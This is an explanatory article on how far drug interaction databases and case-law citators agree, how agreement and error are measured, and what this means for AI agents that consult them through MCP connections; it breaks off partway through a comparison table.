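# How reliable are the reference databases that AI agents consult? Drug interaction databases, case-law citators and the limits of cross-checking

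## Curated references and the agents that consult them

A curated reference is a database whose entries editors select, write or label, and which its publisher offers as reliable enough for professional use. Pharmacists and doctors rely on drug interaction databases, which list pairs of medicines that affect one another. Lawyers rely on citators, which list the later court decisions that cite a given case and label how those decisions treated it. Both exist because no practitioner could read all the clinical studies or published court opinions they draw on. Since early 2026 several publishers have opened these databases to AI agents, meaning AI systems that look things up, use tools and work towards a goal with little human direction.

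### Drug interaction databases

Two medicines interact when one changes the effect of the other. Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug. Simvastatin then builds up in the blood and can destroy muscle tissue. Nobody can memorise all the interacting pairs. A patient on ten medicines has 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and a hospital that stocks 1,500 drugs has more than a million.

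A drug interaction database holds one entry per pair. The simvastatin interaction, set out in the layout that the commercial databases broadly share, looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Drug pair | Simvastatin and clarithromycin |
| Severity rating | Contraindicated, the top grade; major, moderate and minor usually follow below it |
| Evidence grade | Good: studies in volunteers, plus case reports of muscle breakdown |
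| Effect | Much higher simvastatin levels, with a risk of muscle damage and kidney failure |
| Advice | Do not combine. Use another antibiotic, or stop simvastatin until the course ends |

Publishers use different scales. Micromedex, one of the large hospital references, grades severity in words like those above. Lexicomp, which Wolters Kluwer has renamed UpToDate Lexidrug, also gives each drug pair a letter from A (no known interaction) to X (avoid the combination). The letter reflects what the prescriber should do more than how severe the harm would be. A missing entry is harder to interpret, because the editors may have examined the pair and found nothing worth listing, or may never have examined it.

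Editors write the entries from published trials, case reports and manufacturers' official labels. Merative's *The knowledge layer imperative*, a marketing article from the company behind Micromedex, describes a knowledge base that clinical pharmacists, nurses, toxicologists and specialist physicians update daily. Merative argues that no AI model could replace them because they know which studies to trust, how to reconcile conflicting evidence, and how general guidance applies to patients with several illnesses. That may be fair, but the need for such judgment is also a reason to expect two competent editorial teams to grade the same drug pair differently.

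The databases have also differed in how often they are updated. *The Gap in Electronic Drug Information Resources*, a 2018 review, cites a 2015 comparison in which Lexicomp's interaction tool was updated daily, two other databases monthly, and the Micromedex interaction module every three months.

Whitney, Jasmin and colleagues (2026) surveyed practising pharmacists in April and May 2024 and analysed 387 responses in *Pharmacist resource use across the United States*. Employers provided Lexicomp to 74.9% of respondents and Micromedex to 62.3%. Access was much more common in hospitals than in community pharmacies. Of the 227 hospital pharmacists, 81.5% had Lexicomp through work and 70.5% had Micromedex. Among the 35 community pharmacists, the figures were 31.4% and 5.7%, and employers most often provided Facts & Comparisons (45.7%). Of the 290 respondents whose employer paid for Lexicomp,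 263 used it regularly, compared with 15 of the 96 whose employer did not.

The overall shares are probably higher than they would be across the whole profession. The researchers recruited through professional email lists and social media. Of the respondents, 44% worked for a pharmacy school or supervised its students, and only 9% worked in community pharmacies.

However, the survey asked about references that a pharmacist opens and reads, while many interaction checks run inside prescribing and dispensing software, which raises an alert when someone enters a risky order. A pharmacist with no Lexicomp login may therefore depend on an interaction database all day without opening one. Medi-Span, another Wolters Kluwer product, and the databases of First Databank (FDB) serve this market. FDB has more than 32,000 retail pharmacies and 3,500 non-federal hospitals as customers, according to its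 home page, *Drug Databases That Empower Critical Decisions*. Pharmacy benefit managers, insurers, retail pharmacies and makers of electronic health records use Medi-Span, according to an executive interviewed in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows*. In July 2026, Wolters Kluwer agreed with Epic, a leading vendor of hospital record systems, to give rural hospitals and community health centres integrated access to both Lexidrug and Medi-Span, as Pennic reported in *Wolters Kluwer Health Partners with Epic to Deliver Integrated Clinical Content Solutions* (2026).

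### Citators

Courts in common-law countries follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer who relies on a case needs to know whether a later court has rejected it. According to Ogden (1993), in *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law*, Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Gray, Maine, based an argument on an English decision that seemed to settle the matter, and the court told him that a later decision had overruled it. He resolved to find every such case he could. His book of overruled, doubted and limited cases appeared in 1821 with about 600 overruled decisions, and by the third edition in 1840 the number had grown to 3,000.

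One of Greenleaf's entries concerns *Brown v. Dawkes*, in which an English court allowed a lawsuit over the words "thou art a pillory knave". He printed "Contradicted by Smith's case" and a page reference beneath it. The entry has the three parts that citators still use: the cited case, a label for the treatment, and the citing case.

Modern citators add a coloured signal. KeyCite, the citator in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, gives a red flag to *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the 1984 Supreme Court decision that told judges to defer to federal agencies on unclear statutes. The flag comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and the treatment is labelled "overruled". A red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag marks less serious criticism or limitation. LexisNexis's Shepard's and Bloomberg Law's BCite use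 their own colours and terms. American lawyers check a case in one of these citators before citing it in a brief, a habit old enough that "to Shepardize" became a verb.

Choosing the label is the hard part, and has been from the start. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who sent Greenleaf his own list of overruled cases, warned him that courts often do not overrule cases directly. A later opinion might leave a holding "shaken", attack it on a single point, or scatter its doubts through a long discussion, where a reader could hardly separate them from the rest. In 1818, Story had proposed a table with a letter for each kind of treatment, D for doubted and O for overruled. Citation indexes adopted that design late in the nineteenth century.

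Today lawyers on the publishers' staff read new opinions and assign treatment labels, while software finds the citations, matches them to the right cases and generates some signals itself. KeyCite's "Overruling Risk" warning, for example, comes from an algorithm that looks for cases resting on a precedent that another court has since overruled, even where no court has mentioned the dependent case. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports 1.4 billion KeyCite validity signals and says that practising attorneys and legal specialists curate and validate its legal content. The announcement does not give separate totals for people and software, but software must account for a good deal of so large a number.

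### Grounding, MCP and a single lookup

A language model on its own answers from its training data, which becomes outdated. It can also produce drug interactions or court cases that do not exist, an error called hallucination. The usual remedy is grounding, in which developers make the system answer from a source it retrieves when the question is asked.

Connecting a model to a source used to require custom software for each pairing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, replaced much of that work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched it in November 2024, according to PPC Land's *Thomson Reuters plugs Claude into CoCounsel Legal with MCP*. A publisher runs an MCP server that offers a set of tools, and any compatible agent can call them.

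Suppose a clinic uses an agent to process prescription requests, and a patient taking simvastatin asks for clarithromycin, which another doctor recommended. The lookup goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent connects to the drug database's server and receives a list of the available tools. One of them checks interactions, and a short description explains what it needs and what it returns.
2. The agent decides whether to use the tool. Josh Young, FDB's vice president of technology, singles this out in Artera's *MCP Explained* (2026) as what makes MCP different: no programmer has fixed in advance when the lookup happens. Conventional dispensing software, by contrast, runs its check on each order.
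3. The agent or its software converts the drug names into codes. Health Samurai's *FDB*, a developer's guide to connecting one record system to FDB's data, lists FDB's own identifiers and RxNorm, the US government's standard drug vocabulary, as codes that the interaction check accepts.
4. The server fetches the entry and returns it in a structured form that a model can easily parse, as Wolters Kluwer's *Exploring MCP* (2026) describes.
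5. The model reads the entry alongside its instructions and the patient's record, and the agent acts. It might hold the order, message the doctor with the suggested alternative, or tell the patient to wait. If the entry came back as "minor", or nothing came back, it might approve the request.

MCP servers can also log each request, and Wolters Kluwer recommends the log as an audit trail of what the agent requested and received. The log is useful after an accident, but it can't be used to tell whether an entry was correct, because a wrong severity rating looks the same as a right one.

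The arrangement differs most from ordinary practice at step 5. A pharmacist who gets an odd result can remember a similar patient, open a second database or ring the doctor. An agent can do the equivalent only if the model treats the result as odd and the developers have given it a second source or a person to consult.

### The connections that opened in 2026

On 13 February Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced plans for Medi-Span Expert AI, a version of Medi-Span for companies that build AI products. Only the MCP server was ready, and only for selected developers. Christian Hartman, the company's vice president for product innovation, told Fierce Healthcare that the first uses could include screening for interactions and duplicate therapies, checking medication orders and reconciling patients' medication lists. The announcement also mentions AI-driven prescription renewals. On its product page,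 *Automated medication workflows call for structured, AI-ready intelligence*, the company promises logic and tools that guide how an AI system interprets the content, so the publisher would influence how the agent applies an entry as well as what the entry contains. Hartman described the aim as safer and more reliable automation, but neither he nor the announcement gave test results.

FDB moved faster, making its server, MedProof MCP, generally available on 31 March, according to Shree (2026) in *FDB Just Launched the First MCP Server for Medication Decisions*. An early adopter is Artera, whose agents talk to patients on behalf of clinics and whose platform serves more than 100 million people. Zach Wood, Artera's head of product, said that patients who call a specialty clinic about a renewal often also ask questions about the medicine that they had no time to ask their doctor. In such a call,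 the database entry reaches the patient with no professional in between. FDB is also building a "Script Agent" to turn a spoken consultation into a structured prescription.

Pennic (2026), in *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*, wrote that MedProof MCP comes close to eliminating the risk of a hallucinated interaction or dose. Artera promotes its discussion with FDB using the phrase "hallucination-free answers". Merative has offered health technology companies limited early access to Micromedex on the same model.

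Legal publishers have been more guarded about giving agents direct access to their citators. On 12 May Thomson Reuters connected CoCounsel Legal, its AI product for lawyers, to Claude, and called the result "fiduciary-grade". Thomson Reuters' *MCP Connector*, the guide to the connection, lists four tools, which start a research run, check its progress, retrieve the finished report and ask a follow-up question. None takes a case name and returns its KeyCite flag. Instead, Thomson Reuters' own agents consult KeyCite inside its system. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025) reported that Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said at the research tool's launch that the company instructs its agents in the use of KeyCite. So an agent built on Claude gets a memo with Westlaw links after a second agent has already interpreted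 the flags.

On 20 August, Thomson Reuters (2026) released a rebuilt CoCounsel Legal across the United States and announced an expanded connection to Claude. The rebuilt product includes a tool that drafts briefs using KeyCite.

LexisNexis describes its own AI system's answers as "validated through" Shepard's, but it set conditions before it would let outside models draw on its content through MCP. In *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI*, Dickason (2026), the company's chief technology officer, reports that the company compared models alone, models with its MCP connector, and its own product, Lexis+ with Protégé. A connector fails the test if the model adds statutes, citations or interpretations that LexisNexis did not supply, or if a reader could mistake the model's own writing for LexisNexis material. Dickason also wants the same question to get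 substantially the same answer each time. He gives no numbers, and his company sells the third option in the comparison, but his concern is concrete, since a model connected to a good source can still mix in its own material.

The non-profit Free Law Project opened CourtListener, its archive of court decisions and filings, to Claude on the same day as the first Thomson Reuters connection, providing a free alternative. According to LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026), an agent can search the opinions, see which cases cite which, and find citations in a brief that the archive does not recognise. A tool for checking whether a case remains good law was still in development in May.

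Most of these vendors' claims concern models that make things up. Grounding is a sensible remedy for that, since an agent that retrieves an entry has less need to invent one, but the vendors assume the entry is correct. If a database omits a dangerous drug pair or grades it as minor, or a citator shows no flag on an overruled case, an agent that follows its source faithfully will carry the mistake into a prescription or a brief and cite a respected name as the authority. Such errors do occur. Drug databases often disagree with one another, citators miss negative treatment, and language models frequently adopt a wrong answer when their source supplies it.

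## Disagreement, error and matters of judgement

*A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Micromedex, Epocrates and Medscape rated the interaction between the antidepressant fluvoxamine and clarithromycin as severe, while Lexicomp rated it as moderate and Drugs.com as minor. At least one publisher may have made a mistake, but the publishers may also define their grades differently, or their editors may weigh the same facts differently.

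Comparisons of reference databases often count errors, differences in definition and differences in judgement all as inconsistency, although they call for different remedies. A wrong entry needs to be corrected. Different definitions need to be translated, which software can sometimes do. If well-informed experts would still disagree about a grade, another lookup won't settle it, and developers have to decide in advance what an agent should do or whom it should ask.

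### Differences that involve no mistake

Differences in drug coverage explain only part of the disagreement between interaction databases. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared all the interactions listed in Micromedex, the British National Formulary (BNF, the UK's standard prescribing reference) and Thesaurus (the French medicines agency's official list). The BNF and Thesaurus include only medicines licensed in their own countries. They covered 984 and 1,001 active ingredients, against 1,967 in Micromedex. When the researchers kept only the ingredients common to all three, the share of listed pairs that appeared in every database rose from 5.7% to 15.6%.

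Gaps in coverage are one reason a missing entry is hard to interpret. According to *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs*, Drugs.com had no entry for 43 of the psychiatric drugs the researchers wanted to check. One was tiapride, which doctors use in alcohol withdrawal.

Editors also set different thresholds for what to list. DrugBank, a research database, includes all theoretical interactions, some of which doctors may never see in practice, according to *Non-interacting, Non-opioid, and Non-barbiturate Containing Acute Medication Combinations in Headache*. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may list too many interactions because they fear the legal consequences of omissions. In *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) found that the Swiss database MediQ lists pairs of vitamin K antagonists,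 an older type of blood thinner, which no doctor should prescribe together. The editors of Pharmavista, another Swiss database, leave these pairs out because they consider the combination clinically implausible. An agent working through a muddled medication list might need such entries, even though a pharmacist hardly would.

Severity scales cause much of the apparent conflict. The three databases that Coumau and colleagues compared use four, five and six levels. The databases that Kontsioti and colleagues studied all have four, but the levels do not line up:

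| Rank | BNF | Thesaurus | Micromedex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe | Contraindicated | Contraindicated |
| 2 | Moderate | Not recommended | Major |
| 3 | Mild | Precautions for use | Moderate |
| 4 | Unknown | Take into consideration | Minor |

The French grades are instructions to the prescriber, whereas the BNF's describe harm to the patient. "Unknown" in the BNF means that editors predict an interaction but have too little evidence to guess the outcome, and 65% of its pairs carried that label. Matching the scales rank by rank therefore places interactions of unknown severity below mild ones. Micromedex's "major" is broad, covering both interactions that may threaten life and those that may need medical intervention to prevent serious effects. That probably helps explain why, in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex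 rated 61% of the same 107 interactions as major, while Drugs.com rated 22% and Lexicomp 16%. Gaps that wide point to different criteria more than to a few misjudged entries.

Some differences between the databases may also be due only to timing. Kontsioti and colleagues collected the BNF and Micromedex data in mid-2018 but used the September 2019 edition of Thesaurus, whose editors could have read newer studies.

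Some publishers write entries for whole drug classes and others for single drugs. When researchers split class entries into pairs, an entry covering ten drugs in each of two classes becomes 100 pairs, so one editorial decision counts 100 times. A class entry can be correct. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a group of antidepressants, which interact with every member of a group of stimulants and decongestants. But the paper also describes a group of cancer drugs, the tyrosine kinase inhibitors, some of which the body absorbs poorly when the patient takes certain stomach-acid medicines. Imatinib needs no special precautions, while a doctor should combine dasatinib with these medicines only if the benefit outweighs the risk. A warning for the whole class would be wrong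 about imatinib, so a difference between two databases on that drug could reflect an error rather than a choice of format.

### Measures of agreement

Take two databases, A and B, and 1,000 drug pairs that both could cover.

| | B lists the pair | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A lists the pair** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **A does not** | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

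Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the two databases match, whether both list the pair or neither does. Here it is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

Overlap, or the Jaccard index, is the number of pairs that both databases list divided by the number that at least one lists. In this table it is 100 out of 300, or 33%. Some researchers instead report the share of one database's pairs that also appear in the other, which is 50% for the same table.

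Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for luck. Each database lists 20% of the pairs. If the two lists had nothing to do with each other, both would still list 4% of pairs (0.2 × 0.2) and both would omit 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would match on 68% by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

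A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Researchers who compare grades often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so "major" against "moderate" lowers the score less than "major" against "minor". Fleiss' kappa is used for three or more sources. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and works better when nearly all items fall into one category.

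The same table therefore yields 80%, 33% and 0.375, and a publisher and a critic could each choose the figure they prefer. Raw agreement is the easiest to inflate, because most drug pairs do not interact. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* compares Drugs.com with WebMD on 19,652 drug pairs and finds 77.2% agreement. Of those matches, 90.6% were pairs for which neither site found an interaction. Without those pairs, about 5,900 remain, and the two sites gave the same grade to 1,419 of them, or 24%.

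Kappa has the same problem, because it also depends on how many unlisted pairs the researchers include. If they leave out the 700 pairs in the table above that neither database lists, kappa falls from 0.375 to −0.5. If they instead add another 9,000 unlisted pairs, it rises to 0.49. In both cases the databases are unchanged and their overlap stays at 33%. Many comparisons start from pairs that at least one database lists, which lowers their agreement scores, so kappas from different studies are rarely comparable.

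### Accuracy, and what disagreement proves about it

To measure accuracy, researchers need a reference standard, an independent judgement such as an expert panel's list or a reading of the court opinions. Sensitivity is the share of true interactions that a database lists, and specificity is the share of harmless pairs that it leaves out. If a panel decides that 150 of the 1,000 pairs interact, and database A lists 120 of them along with 80 harmless pairs, its sensitivity is 120/150, or 80%, and its specificity is 770/850, or 91%.

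*Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) checked both sources against a list of 360 dangerous drug pairs that an expert panel had prepared for the US government. DrugBank contained 211 of them, a sensitivity of 59%. NDF-RT, a drug vocabulary from the Department of Veterans Affairs that then included interactions, contained 207, or 58%. A list of this kind has no harmless pairs, so it cannot measure specificity, and a database that listed every conceivable pair would score 100% for sensitivity.

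Building a reference standard takes a lot of expert time, but anyone with subscriptions to two databases can count how often they disagree. If a question has a true yes-or-no answer, one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so the rate of disagreement sets a minimum for the databases' combined error rate.

If two sources differ on a share *d* of items and are both wrong on a share *b*, their error rates add up to *d* + 2*b*, because exactly one source is wrong on each item where they differ. Their average error rate is therefore *d*/2 + *b*, which is at least *d*/2. In the worked example the databases differ on 20% of pairs, so their average error rate is at least 10%. This doesn't show which database is wrong more often. One could have no errors and the other be wrong on 20% of pairs, or each could be wrong on 10%.

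Let *u* be the share of items on which three sources are not unanimous. At least one source is wrong on each of those items, so the three error rates add up to at least *u* and average at least *u*/3. The average exceeds *u*/3 if the lone dissenter is sometimes right, because the other two are then wrong. This version suits case law, where lawyers have three main citators to compare. Both minimums also hold when there are more than two possible answers, as long as only one is correct.

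Data from Peters and colleagues show that the actual error rate can be far above the minimum implied by disagreement. DrugBank and NDF-RT both contained 146 of the 360 dangerous pairs. DrugBank alone had 65 more and NDF-RT alone had 61, so they differed on 126 pairs, or 35%. Their average error rate therefore had to be at least 17.5%. Measured against the panel's list, it was 42%, because both databases lacked the remaining 88 pairs, which comparing the two could not have revealed.

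Agreement therefore does not prove that databases are correct. If *d* is zero, *b* can still take any value. It may also be large because databases borrow from one another. According to *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*, Drugs.com draws on several leading databases, including Multum and Micromedex. When Drugs.com and Micromedex give the same answer, a user may be reading one editorial team's opinion twice. Editors with no commercial connection can also make the same error if they rely on the same misleading study or the same manufacturer's label.

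The proof also assumes that both sources answer the same question, and the innocent causes of difference show that they often don't. "Is there any theoretical interaction?" and "Should a doctor hear about it?" can have different true answers. Fixing the question from the user's side, for example "Should this clinic's agent hold this order?", avoids this problem. If each database's entry counts as a yes or a no to that question, then whenever two entries differ, one of them is wrong for the clinic, however good the publisher's reasons were. The BNF's editors make no mistake when they leave out a drug that nobody sells in Britain, but an agent makes one if it treats the missing entry as clearance to approve the drug.

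### Questions without a single right answer

Kontsioti and colleagues found that Thesaurus gave its lowest grade, "take into consideration", to the interaction between the antidepressant paroxetine and the opioid painkiller tramadol. The BNF rated the same interaction severe and Micromedex rated it major. Paroxetine blocks the enzyme that turns tramadol into its more active form, so the painkiller may work less well. Taking the two drugs together also raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, which *Serotonin syndrome in the acute treatment landscape of migraine* describes as the rarer and potentially life-threatening form of serotonin toxicity.

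Several parts of this case are questions of fact, including whether paroxetine blocks the enzyme, whether the syndrome can kill, and what fraction of patients on both drugs will develop it, even if nobody has counted them. The grade is a matter of judgement. The BNF defines "severe" by what the result may be and does not mention how often it happens, so an interaction that kills one patient in 100,000 qualifies. A French editor could reasonably give the same interaction a low grade and save the stronger warnings for more common harms, so "severe" and "take into consideration" can both be defensible here. Thesaurus raised the pair to "not recommended" in its 2020 edition, which could have been the correction of a mistake or a change of view about how much risk is acceptable.

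Hochheiser and colleagues, a group of drug interaction and informatics specialists, responded to this difficulty by omitting "severity" from their proposed standard entry. They ask editors to state separately what the harm is, whether it is serious, how often exposed patients suffer it, and what the prescriber should do. For warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, their example entry lists the bleeding as serious and puts the risk of upper gastrointestinal bleeding at about three times that of warfarin alone. The advice is still a judgement, but readers can see the basis for it. Hochheiser and colleagues expect frequency data to be unavailable for most interactions. In those cases, an editor who combines everything into one grade has to guess the frequency.

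Experts also disagree about what belongs in the grade. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, consulted a panel from database publishers, hospitals and public agencies. The panel treated severity and probability as separate criteria. One member argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists, because doctors should then accept less risk. On that view, the right grade could change when a new drug comes onto the market, even though the old combination is no more harmful than before.

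In *Validation of a transparent decision model to rate drug interactions*, a clinical pharmacologist and Micromedex gave the same rating in only 89 of 200 cases, partly because Micromedex had no information on 62 of the interactions. A written decision procedure matched the pharmacologist in 156 cases. So part of what looks like irreducible judgement may follow unwritten rules, and publishers could reduce that part by stating their rules.

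Case law has a similar problem. Suppose the federal appeals court in San Francisco decides a point, and the one in Chicago later calls its reasoning unpersuasive. Neither court can overrule the other, so the first decision still binds trial courts in its own region. A citator is wrong if it labels that decision "overruled", and also if it shows no negative treatment, since anyone can find the disagreement by reading the Chicago opinion. A range of other labels would be acceptable, and careful editors might differ over whether the Chicago judges criticised the decision or merely declined to follow it.

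A yellow flag in KeyCite would also be accurate, since the decision has drawn criticism but no court has reversed or overruled it. How much the flag matters depends on the court hearing the lawyer's case. The decision still binds a San Francisco trial court, while a judge in Texas is free to choose between the two views and may find the criticism persuasive. Even a correct label can be irrelevant because, as Vanderbilt University's research guide notes, the later court may have rejected the case on a different issue from the one the lawyer needs. The guide recommends reading the later cases.

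### Agreement falls as judgement enters

*Potential Drug Interactions in Adults Living in Manaus* (2022) shows how agreement between databases changes with the question asked. In 2019, interviewers visited homes in Manaus, a city in the Brazilian Amazon, and recorded the medicines people had taken in the previous 15 days. The analysis covered the 752 adults who had taken two or more. In early 2021, the researchers checked each person's medicines in Micromedex and in Lexicomp, which they accessed through the medical reference UpToDate. Because they checked the same drug lists in both databases over the same two months, differences in dates and in the choice of drugs explain little of the result.

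Lexicomp flagged at least one interaction for 329 people and Micromedex for 227, with 212 flagged by both. Lexicomp alone therefore flagged 117, Micromedex alone flagged 15, and neither flagged 408. Of the people flagged by either database, 62% were flagged by both. Raw agreement was 82% and kappa was 0.631. The databases differed on 132 people, or 17.6%. If each person either did or did not have a combination worth a warning, one database was wrong about each of those 132, so the average error rate was at least 8.8%. The researchers did not follow the participants to see who came to harm, so they could not say which one was wrong in each case. These figures may also overstate agreement, because both databases can flag the same person for different pairs of medicines.

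The imbalance between 117 and 15 looks more like a difference in inclusion thresholds than scattered mistakes, and the individual pairs support that reading. The researchers found 20 interactions that Lexicomp rated as major or as having excellent evidence but that were missing from Micromedex. Thirteen were major, but Lexicomp graded the evidence for all of them as only fair. The other seven had excellent evidence, but most were minor. An editor who required both a serious outcome and good evidence would leave out nearly all 20. Many of the disputed pairs involved orphenadrine, a muscle relaxant that Brazilians often take in a single product with the painkiller dipyrone. Databases built for richer countries usually lack such products, so users have to enter the ingredients one by one.

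On severity, kappa dropped to 0.398. Lexicomp rated 61.2% of its interactions moderate, while Micromedex rated 62.6% of its own major, even though the researchers had merged Micromedex's "contraindicated" grade into "major" to make the scales comparable. The drop fits the idea that databases disagree more when their editors' judgement plays a larger part, but it doesn't prove it, because the databases also define their grades differently and kappa is not strictly comparable between a question with two possible answers and one with several grades.

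Kappa was lowest, at 0.311, for the quality of the evidence. Editors can look up whether anyone has run a controlled study, but they must judge which studies count and whether data on a similar drug is good enough. Most interactions in both databases were also graded "fair", which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa.

The verbal labels for these numbers are unhelpful because they depend on the scale used. The Manaus researchers call 0.398 "poor" agreement, using a scale on which anything below 0.40 is poor. Coumau and colleagues also obtained 0.398, for high-risk interactions in their Swiss comparison, but called it "fair" because they used a different scale. On that second scale, the Manaus result of 0.631 for the presence of an interaction, which its researchers call "fair", would be "substantial".

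At a clinic in Manaus, the choice of database would determine whether an agent raised any warning for about one in six of these adults. The choice would matter even more if the agent were told to stop orders only for major interactions, since most of the interactions flagged by Micromedex would stop an order, while most of those flagged by Lexicomp would not.

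## How far drug interaction databases agree with one another

Researchers have run comparisons like the Manaus study for more than twenty years. They first compared lists of the most dangerous interactions, then whole databases, and have also tested databases on the medicines of particular groups of patients. Agreement is low in almost every study, but how much that matters to an agent checking a prescription depends on what the researchers counted.

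### Four lists of major interactions

*Concordance of Severity Ratings Provided in Four Drug Interaction Compendia* (Van Bergen, Hansten and colleagues, 2004) was one of the first systematic comparisons. It compared the interactions that four American references, including the Micromedex interaction program, rated most severe in autumn 2001. It covered only prescription medicines that community pharmacies were likely to dispense. Of the 406 interactions that received the top rating in at least one reference, 291 had it in only one, 71 in two, 35 in three and 9 in all four.

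All four references gave their top grade to only nine of the 406 interactions (2.2%), but that figure overstates the disagreement a user would have found, because unanimity gets harder with every extra reference. The four lists contain 574 entries in total, and 291 of them (51%) appear in no other list. When a pharmacist saw a top-grade warning in one reference, there was therefore a roughly even chance that none of the other three gave the interaction the same grade, which is still poor agreement on the interactions that ought to be least controversial.

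The researchers also calculated an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely several ratings of the same item resemble one another. The result was −0.092, where 1 would mean identical ratings. It is low partly because the researchers left out every pair that no reference gave its top grade. This lowers the score just as leaving out unlisted pairs lowered kappa in the worked example above.

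Daniel Malone of the University of Arizona, one of the researchers, explained the disagreement in *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions*, a news article about the study. The references used different scales, and their editors usually had little evidence beyond a few case reports, an animal experiment or a small study of blood levels. "There is no gold standard for comparison," he said.

In the same article, David Juurlink, a physician and pharmacologist in Toronto, saw a "disconnect from clinical reality" in the interactions to which three or four references gave the top grade. The table left out combinations that regularly put patients in hospital, such as ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs, with diuretics that make the body retain potassium. If he was right, even the interactions on which the references agreed were a poor guide to where the harm was. Malone's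 group had also asked an expert panel to draw up a separate list of 25 interactions, which Juurlink thought was closer to everyday practice.

### Whole databases

*Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner et al., 2017) examined the complete interaction tables of FDB, Micromedex and Multum, which feed alerts into American prescribing software. It counted pairs of clinical drugs (specific products such as a 20 mg simvastatin tablet), so one interaction between two ingredients can produce dozens of pairs. FDB had 1.6 million pairs, Micromedex 4.5 million and Multum 4.8 million. Together they contained 8.6 million different pairs, of which 79% appeared in only one database and 5% in all three.

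Because FDB listed only 1.6 million pairs, the three databases could have shared at most 19% of the total. They actually shared 5%, about 430,000 pairs, or roughly a quarter of FDB's list. So FDB's editors were more selective, but most of the pairs they selected were missing from at least one of the other two databases.

Kontsioti and colleagues found almost the same pattern in the BNF, the French Thesaurus and Micromedex. Of 121,351 pairs of ingredients, 78% appeared in only one database, 16% in two and 5.7% in all three. The comparison with the American result is rough because one team counted products and the other counted ingredients. Still, it suggests that national differences in licensing are not the main cause of disagreement, since three databases competing for the same American hospitals overlapped no more than databases from three countries.

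Restricting the comparison to the 690 ingredients that all three databases covered raised the overlap to 15.6%, but 56% of the remaining 44,719 pairs still appeared in only one database, and a third appeared only in the BNF. Micromedex has the longest list overall, but the BNF is the most inclusive for medicines that all three cover. It contained 71% of the Thesaurus pairs and 60% of the Micromedex pairs, while Thesaurus contained only 43% of the BNF pairs. Most BNF entries are predictions graded "unknown", so these probably account for much of the BNF's extra pairs.

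The evidence ratings support that reading. Pairs that the BNF or Micromedex listed on weaker evidence were more likely to be missing from the other. Editors have to decide how much evidence justifies an entry, and their published rules leave room for judgement. Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy*, for example, defines an interaction as a "clinically meaningful" change in a patient's exposure or response to a drug.

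Coumau and colleagues point out that sources disagree about how strongly particular drugs affect the liver enzymes that break down other medicines. As with the class entries described earlier, a single decision about one drug's effect on an enzyme can add or remove an entry for every medicine that enzyme breaks down.

However, some of the interactions that one or more databases omit are not speculative. Micromedex had no entry for the antifungal voriconazole with the erectile dysfunction drug tadalafil, although voriconazole raises tadalafil levels. The BNF omitted flecainide with propafenone, two drugs for irregular heartbeat. Thesaurus omitted niacin with statins, a combination that can destroy muscle tissue. The BNF rated that interaction severe, and Micromedex rated it major. An agent connected to only one of these databases would miss a warning about at least one of the three combinations.

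### The medicines patients take together

Drug interaction databases contain many pairs that doctors never prescribe together, so several teams have instead checked the medicines patients actually take. Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, recorded everything that 627 patients at two German hospitals were taking, including over-the-counter medicines and supplements. Patients took an average of 5.3 products. The researchers then checked the combinations in Stockley's, a British professional reference; Drugs.com, which is free and written partly for patients; and the Swiss database MediQ.

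Together, the three databases listed 1,684 different drug pairs. MediQ had 1,161, Drugs.com 923 and Stockley's 706. All three listed 318 of the pairs, or 18.9%, which is more than three times the overlap between whole databases. This is presumably because editors have had more reason, and more evidence, to examine the medicines that patients commonly combine.

The severity ratings were much further apart. All three databases gave the same grade to only 55 pairs. Stockley's rated 264 of its pairs severe, Drugs.com 133 and MediQ 10. Some of this comes from MediQ's sparing use of its top grade, and software could in principle correct for a database that was always one step milder than another. The individual pairs show why this wouldn't be enough:

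| Pair | Patients taking it | Stockley's | Drugs.com | MediQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and enoxaparin (a blood thinner) | 21 | Moderate | Severe | Moderate |
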